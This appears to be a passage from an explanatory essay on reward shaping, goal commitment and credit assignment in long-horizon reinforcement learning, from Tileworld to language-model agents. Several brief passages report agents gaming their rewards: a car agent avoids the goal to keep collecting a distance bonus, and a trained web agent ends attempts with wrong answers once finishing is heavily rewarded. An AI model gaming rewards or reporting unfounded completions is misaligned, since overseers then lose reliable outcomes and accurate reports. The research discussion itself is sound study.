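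Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, review what went wrong with these bonuses. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict can get stuck in front of a television that shows random noise, because it never learns to predict the next image. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a popular curiosity bonus, random network distillation, tends to seek out dangerous situations, a similar problem that researchers called "dancing with skulls".

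The opposite preference can also fail. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) describes agents rewarded for correctly predicting what they will see next. This reward can help in a dangerous environment, where surprises are usually bad, but in a safe one the agent may just stare at a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

Methods for converting curiosity into a safe form had worked in small grid worlds, but when Forbes and colleagues tried them in *Montezuma's Revenge*, none did better than plain curiosity. One method gives the agent curiosity bonuses throughout a game, then cancels them all with a penalty at the end. Because the agent discounts the future, that penalty has to be enormous to cancel an early bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a game of 2,000 steps, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a penalty of more than 500 million. Agents trained this way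 never scored a point in the test runs.

Another method gradually reduces the bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell as the bonus shrank and never recovered. In this game, at least, the agent seems to need the curiosity bonus for longer than the method provides it.

Forbes and colleagues then designed a bonus that uses separate forecasts of the game score and of future curiosity rewards. It corrects the curiosity reward only when that reward would make the agent favor an action other than the one that looks best for the score. A version that phases in the corrections during training scored significantly higher than plain curiosity over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). They tried three versions and tested them in only one game, so this is modest evidence that an agent can use a curiosity reward without being diverted from its goal.

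### Rewarding useful knowledge

Lidayan and colleagues offer a general explanation of why curiosity sometimes helps and sometimes fails. They treat learning as a decision problem in which the agent's situation includes both where it is and everything it has observed. The value of that situation has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's position would be worth if it had learned nothing, and the value of information is how much more it can expect to gain because of what it has learned.

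Suppose a founder spends a month trying to sell to hospitals and wins no customers, but learns that she should concentrate on schools. The lesson raises her chance of a sale from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. If the sale is worth 100, her opportunity is worth 2 without the lesson, and the information adds 1. An internal reward that counts only customers would give her no credit for what she learned.

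The noisy television is surprising, but its value of information is zero because nothing shown on it improves the agent's later decisions. A bonus for surprise would still reward the agent for watching it. A good curiosity reward would track whether the agent is learning something useful, which is much harder to measure than surprise.

Lidayan and colleagues extend the shaping theorem by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history. They prove that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, a bonus based on such a potential eventually stops distorting the agent's behaviour if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. For example, if an agent is in a room with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, the potential could be the number of different levers it has tried, which can't rise above 100. Once the potential stops rising, the agent gets the same bonus whatever it does,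 so it has no reason to pull any lever except the rewarding one. In their simulation, an agent with this bonus settled on the right lever, while one that got a bonus for varying its choices kept switching between the right lever and the others.

They also trained an agent to drive a car out of a valley. The engine is too weak to climb straight to the goal, so the car has to back up the opposite slope first to build momentum. The agent loses one point per step until it arrives, and each attempt lasts at most 200 steps.

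- When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus.
- When they converted the distance into a standard potential, the agent no longer had a reason to avoid the goal, but it didn't learn any faster. They suspect that the penalty for rolling back downhill cancelled the encouragement too soon.
- When they used a smoothed record of the greatest distance the car had reached so far, the agent explored further and learned to reach the goal sooner.

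The record works better because a temporary retreat carries no penalty. Long projects also involve retreats, such as dropping a product that has some customers to build a better one. But while the researchers knew that distance from the bottom was worth learning about, a founder may not know which kinds of experience will eventually help her sell the company, so she can't be sure what to record.

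Their guarantee also applies only late in training, once the potential has almost stopped rising. An agent that repeatedly pulls levers reaches that point quickly, but an agent running its first company may still be learning about its market in year nine. The bonus can still lead it away from the sale then, with little time left to correct the mistake.

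## When sticking to a goal pays

The bird that Sorg and colleagues simulated needed an internal reward only until it could plan far enough ahead. Commitment to a goal may similarly help agents with limited abilities. Bratman argues for commitment largely because agents have limited time to think. In the early 1990s, computer scientists began testing his argument by comparing the scores of committed and uncommitted agents in a simulated world.

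### Bold and cautious agents

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced that world, called Tileworld, in 1990. An agent moves tiles into holes on a grid, steering around obstacles, and scores points for each hole it fills. Objects appear and disappear while the agent acts, at rates the researcher chooses, so a hole can vanish while the agent is on its way there or still deciding whether to go.

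David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran experiments on a simplified version in 1991. There are no tiles, so the agent scores by reaching a hole. It can see the whole grid, and it plans a route to one hole at a time. *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, by Simari and Parsons, later adopted the same simplifications. In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, planning can take time, and the agent stands still while the world keeps changing. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before making another, while a cautious agent reconsiders after every action. Kinny and Georgeff found that an agent's score depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

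Planning time matters so much because replanning multiplies it. Suppose a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one step, and each round of planning takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 steps. The cautious agent plans before every move and needs 30. Whether either agent arrives in time depends on how long holes last.

| Chance that the hole vanishes at each step | Bold agent arrives in time | Cautious agent arrives in time | Difference |
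|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 97.0% | about 2 points |
| 2% | 78.5% | 54.5% | 24 points |
| 20% | 6.9% | 0.1% | about 7 points |

Boldness makes the most difference when the world changes at a moderate rate, because both agents nearly always reach the hole when it changes slowly and nearly always fail when it changes fast. The calculation leaves out the reason for being cautious, which is that a better hole may open up nearby. If planning took no time, both agents would need ten steps, and the cautious one could also switch to the better hole.

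### Pollack's replication

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld because she thought the original gave agents very little to deliberate about. In the new version, tiles and holes have shapes, and a tile that matches its hole earns more points. The agent can carry several tiles at once, but a heavier load burns more fuel, and the agent has to visit a gas station before it runs out.

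She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, and the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. She ran 51 trials of each combination, nearly 8,000 in all, and each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks.

More committed agents tended to score higher. Pollack describes the difference between the most and least committed agents as "not enormous", but it was statistically clear at all but the slowest and fastest of the 11 rates of change, 1 and 60 on her scale. It was clearest at a rate of 20, where it was seven times its standard error. The difference grew and then shrank as the rate increased, but it never became negative.

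Pollack attributes the rise to the time thinking takes. In a slow world, few new options appear, and the agent has time to consider them all. As the world speeds up, more options appear and the agent has less time for each. She attributes the later fall to missed opportunities. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of the possible tasks, so passing up a good one hurts its performance more.

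She also found that making an agent more committed raised its score only up to a point, and making it less committed lowered its score only down to a point.

These results support Bratman's argument that sticking to a goal saves thought. They are weaker evidence about long plans, because a Tileworld agent can choose again as soon as it fills a hole. A bad commitment wastes one trip across the grid, whereas a founder who commits to the wrong company may lose years.

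### Agents that can work everything out

Kinny and Georgeff compared committed agents only with one another. To find out how far such agents fall short of the best possible behaviour, Simari and Parsons treated Tileworld as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem. It specifies every possible state of the world, the available actions, the probability of each result and the rewards. Solving it gives an optimal policy, meaning the best action in every state.

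An agent with such a policy doesn't need to commit to a goal, because the policy gives an action for every state. But the policy is hard to compute. On a grid with n squares on each side, the agent can be in any of n² squares, and each square either has a hole or doesn't, so there are n² × 2^(n²) states. That is about a million for a 4×4 grid and 839 million for a 5×5 grid. Simari and Parsons put the practical limit for an exact solution at one of those two sizes. A 7×7 grid has more than 10¹⁶ states.

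For larger grids, the agents used approximations. One tracks only the three nearest holes. Another combines the solutions of four overlapping 4×4 grids into a 7×7 window that moves with it. These agents were compared with a belief-desire-intention agent, which chooses one hole, plans a route and decides from time to time whether to reconsider.

On the 7×7 grid, the best approximation beat the belief-desire-intention agent even when that agent could replan without losing any time. On a 20×20 grid, the belief-desire-intention agent did far better when the world changed slowly and never did worse, even though it lost two steps each time it planned. When the world changed very quickly, the scores were close because holes vanished before any agent could reach them.

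The reversal is weaker evidence for commitment than it looks. On the large grid, the agents with approximate policies could see only three squares in each direction, while the belief-desire-intention agent could see all 400 squares, which must account for some of its advantage. But this wider view depends on commitment, because the agent can handle the whole grid only by planning for one hole and ignoring nearly everything else that might happen.

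In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) proved that if a belief-desire-intention agent always picks the best goal and the best plan for it, its plan prescribes the same actions as the optimal policy, provided that both break ties in the same way. An agent with intentions can therefore act optimally. Its weakness is that it has to choose a goal before it has worked out what achieving it would take or how likely it is to succeed. Simari and Parsons also point out that there is no practical reason to derive intentions from an optimal policy, because an agent that has the policy can simply follow it.

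For an agent that works alone and has stable preferences, commitment, like internal reward, therefore seems to help only if the agent is bounded. Nearly all agents are. Even a 20×20 grid with holes, which is simpler than a company, has about 10¹²³ states by the same formula, far more than any computer could list.

Pollack's results in slowly changing worlds fit the expectation that a bounded agent gains less from commitment as its thinking gets faster. An agent with plenty of time between events loses little by reconsidering at each one.

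### People who stick too long

People hold on to goals even when they have plenty of time to think. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a 2025 review by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, argues that this habit is useful more often than it seems. A stable goal saves thought, as Bratman said. It also protects people from temptation and can motivate them when the eventual reward is too distant or abstract to do so.

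They describe an experiment in which participants tended to choose a goal based on what had been rewarding before, then planned carefully how to reach it. Simari and Parsons identified this order, choosing a goal before planning for it, as the weakness of belief-desire-intention agents. But it saves thought, because a person doesn't have to plan how to reach every goal she might choose.

Most of the laboratory evidence, however, shows people persisting too long. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had 30 people play a fishing game in a brain scanner and again outside it. On each turn, the player is offered amounts of crab, fish and octopus, and adds one of the three to a net. The net can hold only one kind, so a player who switches has to throw away everything in it. Only a full net earns a reward. The offers drift from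 turn to turn, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a sudden large jump.

The researchers compared the players with a computer model that simulates how the offers might develop and picks the kind of seafood likely to fill the net soonest. This model predicted people's choices better than simpler rules did, so the players were looking ahead to some extent. But they abandoned nets less readily than the model did, and this bias grew as the net filled. The bias was fairly stable, since people who showed more of it in the scanner tended to show more of it outside.

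The researchers then gave the game to 26 patients with brain damage. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, was associated with weaker commitment, and those patients did better at the game. Normal human commitment was therefore a handicap, at least in this game. According to the review, a habit can lower scores in one game and still help over a lifetime, because thinking takes effort and other people rely on your plans. That is plausible, but the fishing game doesn't test it. The game's offers also often jump without warning, which favours people who switch easily.

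### Progress that has already been made

Players in the fishing game lose progress when they empty the net, so sticking with a goal could reflect attachment to it or reluctance to waste past effort. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) mostly avoided this problem by letting players keep their progress when they switched goals.

In the game, players collect tokens of three suits, which are cats, hats and cars. In most versions, completing a suit takes seven tokens and earns ten points, and an incomplete suit earns nothing. Each round, the player turns over a card for one suit and may receive a token. During each block of 30 rounds, one suit is easier to collect than the others. For example, its cards might produce a token 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other suits. When the block ends, a different suit becomes the easy one.

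Persisting is sometimes right here. If a player has six cats when cats become scarce and hats become plentiful, the last cat will take 1/0.2 = 5 rounds on average, while seven hats would take 7/0.8 = 8.75, so she should finish the cats. If she has five cats and one hat, the two remaining cats would take 10 rounds on average and the six remaining hats 7.5, so she should switch.

Aenugu and O'Doherty built an agent that makes this kind of estimate and always pursues the suit it expects to finish soonest. When that suit wasn't the one with the most tokens so far, people tended to choose the one with the most tokens. They chose the faster suit more often in the second half of a block, so the problem was partly that they needed time to learn which suit was faster. But in both halves, they chose it less often than the agent did.

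The researchers explain the pattern with a model of momentum, in which progress towards a goal adds to its value and the added value carries over into later rounds. A goal that has been going well therefore keeps its appeal for a while after progress stops. They report that this model fits people's choices better than the alternatives they tried.

Momentum is an internal signal of progress, but it is based on what the player has already collected. A good value function would drop as soon as the agent learned that cats had become scarce. A founder guided by momentum might keep investing in a product because last year's sales were good, even after her main customers had said they were leaving.

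People can also become attached to a goal before they have made any progress. In *Because I want to*, Chu and Schulz (2022) asked adults and children to choose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before choosing, and others only afterwards. According to the review by Holton and colleagues, those who had already chosen mostly kept their goal after learning what it would require, although they had not yet put any work into it. *Because I want to* proposes that adopting a goal is rewarding in itself because people immediately know what to do.

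### Protection from temptation

A person may drop a good plan because something pleasant is close at hand. Psychologists describe this tendency with hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. A common formula is

value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. Suppose the founder can take an evening off, worth 50 to her, or keep working and finish a product demonstration two days later, worth 80. With k equal to 1 per day, her preference changes as the evening approaches.

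| Days until the evening off | Value of the evening off | Value of the demonstration | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.2 | the demonstration |
| 5 | 8.3 | 10.0 | the demonstration |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.0 | the evening off |
| 0 | 50.0 | 26.7 | the evening off |

With a fixed discount factor, her ranking of the two would stay the same as the evening approached, but under hyperbolic discounting it will change unless something stops her from reconsidering. If she decides ten days ahead and doesn't reconsider, she gets the result she preferred for most of that time.

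Holton and colleagues suggest that attention helps people stick to a goal, because someone who has settled on cooking dinner may not even notice the takeaway she passes. The fishing experiment provides some evidence for this. Outside the scanner, players also had to remember where pictures of the three kinds of seafood had flashed on a screen. They were faster and more accurate for the kind they were collecting, although they knew that this task had no effect on the game. Their accuracy for that picture improved the longer they pursued the goal, while their accuracy for the others stayed the same. Players whose attention favoured the current goal more strongly also persisted more. The correlation was 0.50, but with only 30 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.73.

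The experiment shows that a goal narrows attention, but it doesn't test the other half of the claim, that a goal suppresses temptation. Players chose between different kinds of seafood, none of which offered an immediate pleasure they would later regret. Holton and colleagues acknowledge that computational researchers have barely explored how goals suppress temptation.

Like the founder's bad mornings, this is a reason for commitment that faster thinking would not remove. An artificial agent trained with one fixed discount factor doesn't have this weakness, so it doesn't need the human remedy for it unless its preferences fluctuate for some other reason.

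### Knowing when to give up

Some psychologists hold that choosing a goal and pursuing it are separate phases. They call their theories Rubicon models, after the river Caesar crossed to commit himself to war. A person first compares possible goals, then stops comparing and works out how to reach the one they chose. This explains stubbornness well, but it doesn't clearly explain how people give up a goal.

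Holton and colleagues propose that people monitor their current goal but not the alternatives, comparing how it is going with a stored standard, such as the progress they expected or what they usually get for their effort. Foraging animals seem to decide when to leave a patch of food in a similar way, by comparing it with the average for the area. The founder might expect ten new customers a month and reconsider if she gets fewer than five a month for six months. She can make this one comparison without continually researching every other job she could have.

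The results of the fishing game support the proposal. A player may have reason to switch because the current offer has collapsed (frustration) or because another offer has improved (temptation). Both influenced players less as the net filled, but the influence of temptation faded faster.

This is roughly the reverse of the filter override in the belief-desire-intention design. Using the human method, the founder could miss an exceptional job offer that the override would catch, but she would notice that her company was failing even if nothing better had turned up. A long plan probably needs both checks, because either a better option or a failing project can justify stopping.

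The monitoring can go wrong in more than one direction. Holton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with more apathetic personalities persisted too long with a sequence of actions, apparently because they failed to stop at the right moment. They also cite a meta-analysis that linked the ability to let go of goals to lower stress and better wellbeing in the general population, but to more depressive symptoms among people at risk of depression.

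### When the goal becomes the reward

The remaining function in the review connects commitment with internal reward. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people take up a sport for exercise or company but want to win once the game starts. A player would struggle to decide where to kick the ball by asking which kick was best for her health and friendships, but she can decide immediately if she is trying to score. A child building a tower of blocks is a similar example with even less at stake. She may work on it for half an hour, get upset if someone interferes, and knock it down as soon as it is finished.

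On this account, adopting a goal creates an internal reward for progress towards it. This may be what rewards a founder during the ten years before she sells her company. But, as with other substitute rewards, she may keep pursuing the target after it has stopped serving the purpose she chose it for. The account is still largely a proposal. Holton and colleagues list as open questions when and how goals become rewarding in themselves, and how to build the same mechanisms into artificial agents.

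Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, combined a lasting subgoal with a reward for progress inside a small neural network. The network solves coloured-grid puzzles by repeatedly updating lists of numbers instead of writing out its thoughts. A slow part issues a subgoal, a direction for those numbers to move in. A fast part does the detailed work, and training rewards it for moving them in that direction. Chadha varied how many steps each subgoal lasted before the slow part replaced it.

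| Subgoal lasts | Training loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No subgoals | 1.640 |
| 1 step | 1.674 |
| 2 steps | 1.638 |
| 3 steps | 1.544 |
| 3 steps, average of five runs | 1.595 |
| 4 steps, average of five runs | 1.601 |

Chadha concludes that persistence is necessary because a subgoal replaced at every step did worse than no subgoal, while one that lasted three steps did best. But the three-step result of 1.544 is close to the best of the five repeated runs, which ranged from 1.540 (best) to 1.662. On average, those runs beat the network without subgoals by only 0.045, which is also their standard deviation, and at least one did worse than that network. Chadha reports repeated runs only for subgoals of three and four steps. If the other settings vary as much from run to run, the single result without subgoals could easily have been 1.595 by luck, and the apparent harm from one-step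 subgoals, 0.034, is smaller than the usual variation between runs.

The loss in the table also measures performance on the training puzzles. On a separate set, three-step subgoals reduced the loss very slightly, from 2.316 to 2.308. The experiment is therefore compatible with a benefit from persistence but doesn't establish one.

Chadha also varied how strongly training rewards the fast part for following its subgoal. In a different training setup, at twice the best strength, the network did worse with subgoals than without them, with a loss of 1.327 against 1.227. When Chadha replaced the learned subgoals with random directions at the same strength, the loss was 1.230, about the same as without subgoals. This suggests that following the learned subgoals too closely caused the harm, though each figure comes from a single run.

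## How far ahead current training looks

Committing to a distant goal helps an agent little if it can't tell which of its current actions advance that goal. Agents mostly learn this in training, and long tasks make it harder. If an agent learns value estimates, each estimate depends on the next one, and the errors add up. If it learns only from final results, as many language models do, it gets one score for hundreds of steps.

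### Errors that add up

Temporal-difference learning updates each estimate from the next one, so information about a company's sale reaches the first day's estimate step by step, and so do errors. Suppose a founder has a 2 per cent chance of selling the company, and each day's estimate of that chance copies the next day's but comes out 0.01 percentage points too high. Over 3,650 days, the errors add up to 36.5 points, so the first day's estimate is 38.5 per cent, even though the company will almost certainly fail.

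These estimates tend to be too high, so their errors don't cancel as random errors in both directions mostly would. In Q-learning, a widely used version of the method, the agent learns a value for each action and assumes that it will next take the action with the highest estimate, which is often the highest because it is too high.

In the 2025 post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, the Berkeley researcher Seohong Park puts the practical limit of current Q-learning at roughly 100 meaningful decisions. He thinks the main reason practitioners almost never use a discount factor above 0.999 is that errors accumulate.

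Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a long row of states, and in each one the agent chooses between two actions. The correct action moves it forward one state, and the other sends it back to the start. The agent learns from recorded moves that cover the whole lock, so it doesn't have to discover the combination by luck.

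One version of the agent learned each value from the estimated value one step later. Another used the sum of the rewards over the next 64 steps plus the estimated value at the end of them. On a lock with 4,096 states, the first version depends on a chain of about 4,096 estimates and the second on a chain of about 64.

As the researchers lengthened the lock from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step agent's performance fell faster than the other agent's. Its value estimates were also much less accurate, and the error grew with distance from the end. Yet both agents had similar TD errors, because each estimate agreed well with the next. A developer who checked only the TD error would have missed that the early values were badly wrong. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

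### Shortening the chain

The researchers then tested agents on four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, it presses buttons to solve Lights Out puzzles, and in the last, a humanoid robot finds its way through a large maze. The agents learned from up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. They received exact positions instead of camera images, so that errors in interpreting images could not explain a failure.

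None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the cubes. Performance often stopped improving well before the data ran out. A network 35 times larger, which took eight days to train, did not master the tasks either.

Adding up rewards over several steps and splitting the agent into a part that chooses a subgoal and a part that reaches it each helped on many tasks. Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA, the only method that made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

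Accumulating error can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four standard methods also failed with the cubes, even though it only imitates recorded behaviour and learns no values. That method improved when it could aim for subgoals. A distant goal also makes the next action harder to choose, much as a founder would find it harder to plan a day's work around "sell the company" than around "find a tenth customer".

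A 64-step method makes the chain 64 times shorter, but the chain still grows in proportion to the task. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) tried to slow that growth by joining stretches together. If an agent can get from A to B in 30 steps and from B to C in 40, it can get from A to C in at most 70. Each round of joining two equal stretches doubles the distance, so 12 rounds are enough to cover 4,096 steps.

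They compared this with one-step TD learning and with a method that learns from how long each recorded journey took rather than from other estimates.

| Task | One-step TD | Recorded journeys | Joined stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| Lights Out, 4×5 buttons | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Lights Out, 4×6 buttons | 13% | 37% | 51% |

Joining stretches did far better than one-step learning, but its advantage over other methods was smaller. Learning from recorded journeys did equally well in the maze, and TD learning over several steps matched it when the researchers tuned the number of steps for each task. Joining stretches also assumes that an action always has the same result, which is roughly true of a simulated robot but not of a sales call. It is not yet known whether the method can work where chance matters, or with rewards for something other than reaching a goal.

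### A horizon of minutes in a game of 45

An agent can win a long game with a fairly short horizon. OpenAI Five, for example, beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions, and that the agent trained for a time with a discount factor of 0.9993, which gives a horizon of 180 seconds. With that discount factor, a win 45 minutes away has less than a millionth of its full weight at the start of a game.

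When OpenAI resumed training with longer horizons, the agent won more often, up to the longest horizon tested, which was between 6 and 12 minutes. A companion paper, *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), gives the discount factor as about 0.999841, which corresponds to a horizon of 14 minutes and raises the weight of the distant win to about 4 per cent.

The team also rewarded the agent along the way for events such as gathering resources. They chose these events using their own knowledge of what leads to victory, and Berner and colleagues say the extra rewards were important for successful training.

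With either discount factor, an agent that makes one decision a day would look years ahead, so getting enough attempts to learn from is a bigger problem for a ten-year plan than discounting. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days on thousands of processors at once, mostly by playing against itself. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to carry over to contests that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies, but nobody can simulate a company that way.

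### One score for 500 steps

OpenAI Five learned a value function alongside its policy. Many developers of language models leave the value function out and compare attempts with one another. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a rule of this kind, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and every attempt gets a weight:

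weight = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes every step of an attempt more likely if the weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to move a shop's records to a new database, each taking 500 steps. One attempt succeeds and gets a reward of 1, and the other seven get 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt has a weight of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure has a weight of about −0.38. All 500 steps of an attempt get that attempt's weight, so any mistakes that did no harm in the successful attempt get +2.65, while the good steps in the failed attempts get −0.38.

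Suppose the agent sensibly made a backup in the successful attempt and in three of the failures. The weights for making a backup add up to 2.65 − 3 × 0.38, or about +1.51. Suppose the agent also deleted a log it might have needed, in the successful attempt and in two of the failures. Those weights add up to about +1.89, so training on this group of attempts reinforces the mistake more strongly than the backup.

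Luck evens out over many groups, so if backups make success more likely, they will appear in successful attempts more often than chance would predict. But 499 other steps also affect each result, so it can take a great many attempts for the difference to show.

The rule also works only when the results differ. If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the average and each attempt has a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing. With the founder's 2 per cent chance of success, this would happen in about 85 per cent of groups, and each group would take a total of 80 years of running companies.

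*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the weights contradict each other. The researchers trained a small language model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Of the actions that the model took in the same situation in several attempts, more than 40 per cent at the peak had a positive weight in one attempt and a negative weight in another. The trained model completed 77 per cent of the shortest chores but only 54 per cent of the longest.

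They also report that over 73 per cent of the attempts gave no learning signal. That figure seems too high because it counts every failure, including those that get a negative weight because another attempt in their group succeeded. But the rule can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Throughout training, between 39 and 47 per cent of attempts completed part of the chore before failing, and they got the same reward as attempts that achieved nothing.

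Even so, a final score has an advantage over a learned value because it doesn't depend on a chain of other estimates. Park's post says that methods of this general kind suffer much less from accumulating error but are noisier. They also need fresh attempts from the current model, which are expensive to collect in most real-world settings.

### How little a final score tells the model

The outcome of an attempt with a one-in-eight chance of success carries about 0.54 bits of information on average. In the database example, that is roughly a thousandth of a bit per step. During pretraining, by contrast, a model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can learn up to 17 bits from each one, though it usually learns much less because most text is easy to predict.

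In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

These numbers measure the amount of information, not its usefulness. Many of the bits in pretraining concern an author's choice of words, while the bit at the end of an attempt concerns exactly what the developer wants to know. Some systems also learn more from each attempt. AlphaGo Zero trained its network to predict the moves its own search preferred, so it learned from every position in a game as well as from the result.

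In a related essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare letting a model reason for longer when it answers with training it for longer through reinforcement learning. He found that using 100 times more computing power for answering typically gave the same improvement as using 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning. He expects such increases in training to become impractical soon.

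Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The lack of data is a good reason not to rely on the exact ratio.

The penalty grows as tasks get longer, whereas a fixed penalty, even a large one, would make training expensive without making it less effective as it goes on. An attempt that takes ten times as long still ends in a single success or failure, so the model gets at most a tenth as much information per hour. Even so, the length of task that language models can complete has grown quickly, which suggests that developers have found ways to compensate or that the models already have most of the knowledge they need from pretraining.

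### Rewards for milestones

Developers can get more information from an attempt by rewarding parts of it. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes MiRA, a Google DeepMind method that rewards an agent for reaching milestones in tasks on websites. If the task is to open the first item on a to-do list, the milestones might be logging in, finding the list, reading it and opening the item.

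Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the milestones and checks whether the agent has reached them. The researchers then train a network to estimate progress from 0 to 1, including at the steps between milestones. If an agent reaches the first of three milestones at step 2 and the second at step 4, its progress at step 3 counts as 0.5. The agent's bonus is proportional to the change in this estimate. The bonus resembles the safe kind that Ng and colleagues identified, but the estimate keeps changing during training, so their guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

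The success rate of Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion weights, rose from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on shopping, mapping, forum and programming sites. This is reported as the headline result for MiRA, but most of the improvement came before MiRA began.

| Training of the 12-billion-weight model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training on these tasks | 6.4% |
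| Imitating successful examples | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then DigiRL | 33.3% |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then MiRA | 43.0% |

DigiRL and WebRL are earlier reinforcement-learning methods that don't reward milestones. When the researchers removed only the milestone rewards from MiRA, its success rate levelled off at about 35 per cent. Those rewards therefore account for about 8 of the 36.6 points, or 13 more tasks out of 165. A smaller model from another family reached 38.8 per cent with WebRL, so MiRA's lead over the best earlier result is less than 8 points.

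MiRA normally combines a one-step TD error with the result of the whole attempt. In another test, the researchers used only the TD error. The success rate fell from about 31 to 25 per cent early in training, because the value function's forecasts were still bad, but later recovered to over 37 per cent.

The milestones are good but imperfect evidence of progress. In a separate check, about a fifth of the attempts that reached every milestone still failed, and about 40 per cent of the successful attempts missed at least one. An agent that finds a better route may therefore receive less reward before it finishes. The trained agent got stuck less often than it had before training, but it ended more attempts with a wrong answer, about 31 per cent of the total. Wang and colleagues suggest that training had rewarded finishing so strongly that the agent finished even when it wasn't sure.

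The same milestones also helped without any reward. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of milestones and had it review its progress at each step, its success rate rose from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent with no further training. This supports the view that signals of progress can stay outside the agent, at least for tasks that take minutes.

### Milestones the environment can check

The ALFWorld researchers developed BEACON, a method that rewards milestones without using another model to judge them. It treats visible changes in the game as milestones, such as the agent picking up an apple or heating it, and divides each attempt at these points. It compares the steps leading to a milestone only with those of other attempts that reached it, then adds this comparison to the usual weight for the final result. In the database example, an attempt that copied all the records correctly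 but failed on the last step would get credit for the copying.

On the longest chores, the small model's success rate was 92.9 per cent with BEACON and 53.5 per cent with GRPO. On the shortest, the rates were 96.8 and 76.7 per cent, so the milestones helped more as the tasks got longer. A rival method, GiGPO, reached 79.5 per cent on the longest chores by comparing actions taken in the same situation across different attempts. Some of BEACON's advantage over GRPO may therefore come from judging steps separately, which doesn't require milestones.

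This is a larger improvement than MiRA's, but the tasks are simpler. A "long" chore is one that takes a perfect player more than seven steps. BEACON also reduces credit by 5 per cent for each step back from a milestone, so a step 100 moves earlier gets less than 1 per cent of the full credit. The method then subtracts the average credit per step, which would give the early steps of a 100-step stretch slightly negative credit even if they were excellent. To avoid this, a developer would need closely spaced milestones or a slower decline in credit.

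BEACON also assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, it hardly matters how it got there. This is reasonable when the milestone is picking up an apple. But a founder who signs her hundredth customer by promising features she can't build will have a much harder year afterwards than one who reached the same milestone honestly.

In both methods, someone outside the agent decides what counts as progress, as Greenblatt's rater does when she scores an hour of work. MiRA's milestones could be checked against the results of many finished attempts, which wouldn't be possible for a startup.

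*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and finds that, throughout the field, researchers create signals for individual steps as final results become less informative. It warns that researchers may train and test agents using the same assumptions about progress. For example, if training and testing both count signed customers, neither will reveal that those customers are about to leave.

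### After training ends

This learning usually happens before anyone uses the agent, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Chen and colleagues distinguish three places where an agent can keep what it learns: the text in its context window, an outside store such as a file, and its weights. An agent with fixed weights can keep new learning only in the first two.

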